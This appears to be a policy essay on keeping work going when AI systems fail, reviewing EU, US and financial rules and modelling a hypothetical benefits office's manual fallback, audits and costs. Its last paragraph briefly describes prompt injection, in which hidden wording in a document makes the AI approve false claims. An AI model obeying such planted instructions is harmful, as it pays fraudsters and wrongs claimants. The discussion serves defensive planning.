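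The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy and robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Companies may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A company can therefore comply without a backup plan. It could also use a second copy of the same software, which would have the same faults. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules.

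The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. An office could therefore be legally required to switch off its AI at short notice, although the article doesn't require it to have a replacement ready. Texas counties were in a similar position when the state decertified their check-in software, but they had about four months to prepare.

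These requirements do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now take effect on December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, only the standard on quality management was ready. The law presumes that a company following the standards meets the matching requirements, so the unfinished standards could still determine what a good backup plan contains.

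### Guidance and rules in the United States

NIST's *Manage* is part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Item 2.4 recommends that organizations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that isn't performing as intended, and that people know who is responsible for doing so. The item itself covers only stopping the system, but its suggested actions also include plans for backup systems to keep operations going, thresholds for bypassing the AI, and criteria for putting a repaired system back into use. Item 2.1 recommends that organizations also consider non-automated methods.

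A companion document from July 2024 covers generative AI, which produces text or images. NIST recommends that organizations using another company's model identify fallbacks, regularly rehearse their response to a failure, and test the fallback, which "may include manual processing". This advice covers much of what went wrong in the election cases, but it is voluntary and gives no method for working out how much of the work a fallback should be able to handle. NIST is also revising the framework.

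A 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets binding rules for federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it decides claims for critical federal benefits. Where practicable, they must give high-impact systems a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. They must also offer people timely human review of a decision, when appropriate, so they need some staff who can decide a case themselves.

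Agencies had a year to meet the minimum requirements, and must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency with no other way to do the work will find it easy to argue for a waiver, so the lack of a fallback could become a reason to keep a system that does not comply.

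*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and wastewater plants. The agencies warn that overreliance on AI can cause operators to lose the skills they need to run equipment safely by hand. They list staff education as the remedy for this risk, but it will help only if it includes running the equipment by hand.

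The guidance ends with human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of unusual behavior, according to SC World's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. A failsafe can shut off a pump before it floods a street, but the town will still need water the next morning, when the operators' manual skills matter more than the failsafe.

### The exit rule for European banks

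Financial firms in the EU have the clearest duty to keep the work going. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Under *Chapter V*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a firm must be able to leave a supplier of computing services without disrupting its business or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients. It needs a documented, tested exit plan and a way to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house.

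AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, says firms need an exit strategy for suppliers that support critical or important functions, which must consider interruptions, falling quality and early termination. A bank that used OpenAI's models for such a function would therefore have to plan for an outage like the one in June 2025, a model that gradually gets worse, and a model that OpenAI withdraws.

DORA does not require the fallback to be manual. A bank can replace one company's AI with another's without involving people in the work, and a bank that handles millions of payments may have no realistic alternative.

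| Rule | Who has to follow it | Stopping the AI | Continuing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Stop control required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Not covered | Backup plans optional |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Must suspend a system that presents a risk | Not required |
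| NIST, Manage 2.4 | Nobody (voluntary) | Recommended | Backup plans among the suggested actions |
| White House memo | Most federal agencies | Must stop using systems that break the rules | Fail-safe where practicable, to limit harm |
| DORA, exit plans | EU financial firms | Not covered | Required when a firm leaves an important supplier |

### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to decide 3,000 claims a day. A person takes 20 minutes to decide a claim and works on claims for seven hours a day, so the office needed about 143 people for this work before it adopted the system. If the system fails, the ten who remain can decide 210 claims a day, or 7% of the total.

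Ten people cannot replace the AI, so the office has to know which claims can't wait. Suppose 5% are urgent, or 150 a day, because the claimant is about to lose a home or has no money for food. Handling these claims is the minimum service. It takes 50 of the 70 staff hours available each day, so the fallback is large enough in theory.

Staff would first have to find the urgent claims, though, and the 20 spare hours spread over 3,000 claims come to 24 seconds each, too little to open and read a file. If the AI normally does the sorting, the fallback would fail at this step. The office could instead add a yes-or-no question about urgency to the application form, so that ordinary software or a clerk could pick out the people who answered yes. Some would answer yes without an urgent need. If more than 210 did so each day, staff would fall behind, so the question should be narrow, such as whether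 the claimant has an eviction date.

The plan also leaves little room for absences. Eight people can decide 168 claims a day, enough to cover the 150 urgent ones, but seven can decide only 147, so no more than two of the ten staff can be away at once. If staff are out of practice and take 28 minutes per claim instead of 20, the office needs all ten to get through the urgent claims.

In a three-day outage, 9,000 claims arrive and staff decide 630, which leaves 8,370 waiting. If the AI can then handle 600 claims a day on top of the usual 3,000, the office clears the backlog in 14 working days. Ten more staff would shorten this only to 13 days, while doubling the spare AI capacity would shorten it to seven. The office therefore needs people for the urgent claims and spare AI capacity for the others, and its contract has to allow for 3,600 claims a day.

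The order in which the AI clears the backlog also affects how long people wait. If it takes the oldest claims first, nobody waits much longer than three working days, though people who apply over the next two weeks will also have a short delay. If it decides each day's new claims first, some people who applied during the outage will wait 14 working days or more.

The ten staff would not be enough if the office lost its supplier for good. If it took four months to bring in another, about as long as the Texas counties had, some 223,000 claims would pile up over 80 working days, and the spare capacity would take about a year and a half to clear them. The office therefore needs something like the exit plan that DORA requires of banks. It should test a second company's system on its own claims in advance, and that company should not depend on the same infrastructure as the first.

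### Records and payments outside the AI

Staff can't decide a claim without the application, the evidence and the payment history. If these exist only in the AI supplier's system, ten experienced people could have nothing to work on during an outage. A nightly copy would leave out that day's applications, including the urgent ones. So new applications should arrive first in a store the office controls, and the AI should read them from there.

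The store should hold each application as the claimant sent it. A copy of the data the AI took from the form would repeat any mistake the AI made, just as a second pollbook printed from the same files would have repeated the first one's errors in Chester County. The logs that Article 26 requires are no substitute either, because they record the system's activity and may not include everything the claimant sent.

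Storing the applications this way also gives every claim a reliable receipt date. If benefits run from the day a person applies, nobody loses money because of an outage, and no court has to decide how much extra time is fair, as judges in Florida and Virginia had to do in 2020.

Staff also need a way to pay people without the AI. In Los Angeles, a poll worker with a paper list would still have needed a tablet to print the code for the touchscreen. An office where only the AI can send payment instructions has the same weakness, because staff could make decisions on paper but could not pay anyone.

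### When to switch, and when to switch back

Ten people together decide 30 claims an hour, so the 150 urgent ones take five hours. To finish them the same day, the office has to switch to manual decisions within two hours of opening. A simple rule would be that the duty manager switches if the AI has produced less than half its usual number of decisions over the past hour. A federal judge chose the same threshold of half for Philadelphia's voting machines, and it covers both partial and complete failures.

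The manager should not wait for the supplier's explanation, just as Westchester's poll workers did not wait for the county's. The manager and a deputy both need the authority to switch to the fallback without asking anyone else.

The office also needs a rule for returning to the AI, since OpenAI's service recovered on July 23, 2026, and then failed again the same day. It could run 50 old claims with known correct decisions through the AI. If the answers are right, the AI takes the non-urgent claims, and staff keep the urgent ones until the end of the day.

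### Practice without long delays

One day a month, staff could rehearse the fallback by deciding all the urgent claims from the office's own records while the AI handles the others. This takes only 50 hours of staff time and does not delay the other claims. Staff who joined after the AI arrived need this practice most, because they have never done the job by hand.

The office could also disconnect the AI for one full day a year to find hidden dependences that a monthly rehearsal would miss, such as a login page or a payment form that only works when the system is running. That would leave 2,790 claims waiting, which the spare capacity could clear in five days. The delay would be a real burden on claimants, but the office can choose a quiet week and warn them.

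### Checking decisions while the AI is running

The switching rule counts missing decisions, so it can't detect an AI that keeps working but gets claims wrong. To catch those errors, the office draws 15 of the day's decisions at random each day, and staff decide those claims again from the original applications. They should not see the AI's answer first, because people tend to follow it, as the mammogram experiments showed. The check covers 300 claims over 20 working days. It takes five hours of staff time a day, or 7% of the total, and gives each person one or two claims a day to practice on.

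If none of the 300 decisions is wrong, the office can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as in a comparison audit of ballots. The limit rises to about 1.6% with one error in the sample and about 2.1% with two.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 30 wrong decisions a day, or 600 a month. The check is also likely to miss much rarer errors. If the AI gets one claim in a thousand wrong, a month's sample has a 74% chance of containing no errors.

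Large faults show up quickly. If an update makes the AI get 10% of claims wrong, the first day's 15 claims have a 79% chance of including at least one error, and two days' claims have a 96% chance. If a fault affects 2% of claims, that chance takes ten working days to reach 95%, and by then the AI will have made about 600 wrong decisions. The office should restart the count after an update, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

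Errors can also be concentrated in one small group. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses every claim from foster carers, who send in six a day. A month's sample has about a 55% chance of including none of those claims. The office can reduce this risk by sampling a minimum number of claims of each type. It also has to sample approvals, since people may appeal a wrong refusal but few will report money they shouldn't have received.

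The office should draw from its own list of applications, not the AI's list of decisions. A claim that the AI lost would be missing from the AI's list, just as ballots that staff never scanned would be missing from a manifest copied from the scanners. The office should also compare the number of claims received with the number decided every day. Texas could have noticed its missing voter registrations much sooner with a similar comparison.

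Some of the disagreements will be the staff's fault. If people get 3% of claims wrong, they will make about nine mistakes in 300. A second person should therefore review each disagreement before the office counts it as an AI error. The review also shows how often the staff are wrong, which the office needs to know before it decides to replace the AI's judgment with theirs.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

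A voter who uses a pen marks the ballot before any machine reads it, and that mark is the vote. The benefits office has a similar original record only if it keeps what the claimant sent. If an AI interviews claimants by phone and writes up their answers, its notes may be the only record. Staff checking a decision against those notes would be in the same position as auditors reading Northampton's printed cards. Recording the calls would help, but even a complete record would not settle every claim, because officials can read the same file and disagree about whether two people are living as a couple.

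Election audits also check a single result, who won, and errors too small to overcome the winner's margin don't change it. The benefits office has 3,000 separate outcomes a day and no such margin. Wrongly approving one person does not make up for the harm of wrongly refusing another. The random check can show that errors are rare, but it corrects only the ones it finds.

The office also can't fall back on the equivalent of a full recount, because deciding one month's 60,000 claims again would take the ten staff about 286 working days. If the check finds a fault, the office has to work out which type of claim it affects and review only claims of that type. Other people with wrong decisions depend on an appeal to correct them, so the human review in the White House rules is as important as the sample.

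Much of the work organizations give to AI has no single right answer to check against. Two good summaries of the same report can differ, even when the same model writes both, because developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA explains. Officials in Elmore County, Idaho, could rescan their ballots and get totals that matched the hand count. But running an old claim through the AI again might produce a different decision, so the office has to keep the original decision and the information the AI used.

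The comparison with elections also holds only if people once did the work and could do it again. That is true of checking in voters and counting ballots, but some AI systems do jobs that were never manual. Suppose a bank's AI screens a million payments a day for fraud. At one minute each, people would need about 16,700 hours a day, or roughly 2,400 full-time staff. A better fallback would be a simple program with fixed rules, such as one that holds any large payment to a new recipient until somebody has looked at it. Industrial plants already use similar fixed-rule automation. The program would miss frauds that the AI catches, but it would not fail for the same reasons, and people could predict its mistakes.

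Some systems have to react faster than a person can, and a simple program may not be good enough to take over. The only fallback then is to stop safely. Before installing such a system, the organization should decide whether it could manage without one.

The benefits office has an advantage over an election office because most of its work can wait a few days and it can rehearse its fallback on any working day. A county has to check in all its voters by the time the polls close and can practice with real voters only a few times a year.

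### Cost

The ten people cost money every day, while a long outage may come once a year or less. If each costs the office $80,000 a year, the total is $800,000, or a little over $1 for each of the 750,000 claims it decides annually. Managers who have already cut 133 jobs may well want to cut the last ten too.

The answer depends on what the ten do on normal days. If they handle appeals, difficult claims and the random check, the office needs them anyway, and the fallback adds only the cost of the separate records, the rehearsals and the spare AI capacity. But if the AI is good enough that two people can do all of that, the office is keeping the other eight mostly for the fallback. Several offices could then share them, if the offices used different AI suppliers and were unlikely to need them on the same day.

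The objection is right for many uses of AI. An office that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot can wait until the chatbot is working again. A manual fallback is worth paying for when the wait would harm people.

### People who make more mistakes than the AI

A fallback could also make decisions worse. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea" and said people don't always judge AI decisions well. In the example, staff decide 630 claims during a three-day outage. At a 3% error rate, they would get about 19 wrong, compared with about six for an AI with a 1% error rate.

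But the AI isn't available during an outage, and without the staff 450 urgent claimants would get no decision until it returned. Accepting thirteen extra errors to avoid that delay is reasonable. The office can reduce the errors by leaving all the non-urgent claims until the AI returns. If the form has already sorted the claims, the 20 spare hours a day give a second person eight minutes to review each urgent one.

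The objection is stronger when the AI is still running but has become less accurate. If its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, it still makes fewer errors than the staff, and switching it off would delay 93% of claims. The office should replace it only when it does worse than people would, or when staff can take over the type of claim it gets wrong. In the EU, the office may not have a choice, because Article 26 requires it to suspend a system that presents a risk.

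A sudden handover can be dangerous, for example when a driver who has stopped paying attention has to take the wheel at high speed. In such cases, stopping in a safe state, as Article 14 requires, is a better fallback than handing control to a person.

### A manual route as a target for fraud

People could also abuse the manual route. Someone whose claim would not get past the AI could wait to apply until there is an outage, and an attacker could try to cause one. Staff working quickly without the AI's cross-checks might favor people they know.

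Election offices have the same problem with ballots that bypass the scanner, which they address with seals, bipartisan teams and records of who handled what. The benefits office could let only the duty manager open the manual route and require two people to approve any large payment. As with a provisional ballot, it could also pay an urgent claimant only the first installment until somebody has rechecked the claim. Once the AI is back, running all 630 manual decisions through it would take about a day of its spare capacity.

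People can also exploit weaknesses in the AI itself. One risk CISA lists is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in something it has to read, such as a document. A fraudster who found wording that made the AI approve false claims could use it about 200 times, on average, before the random check picked one out. On the manual route, the fraudster would have to get every false claim past a person.
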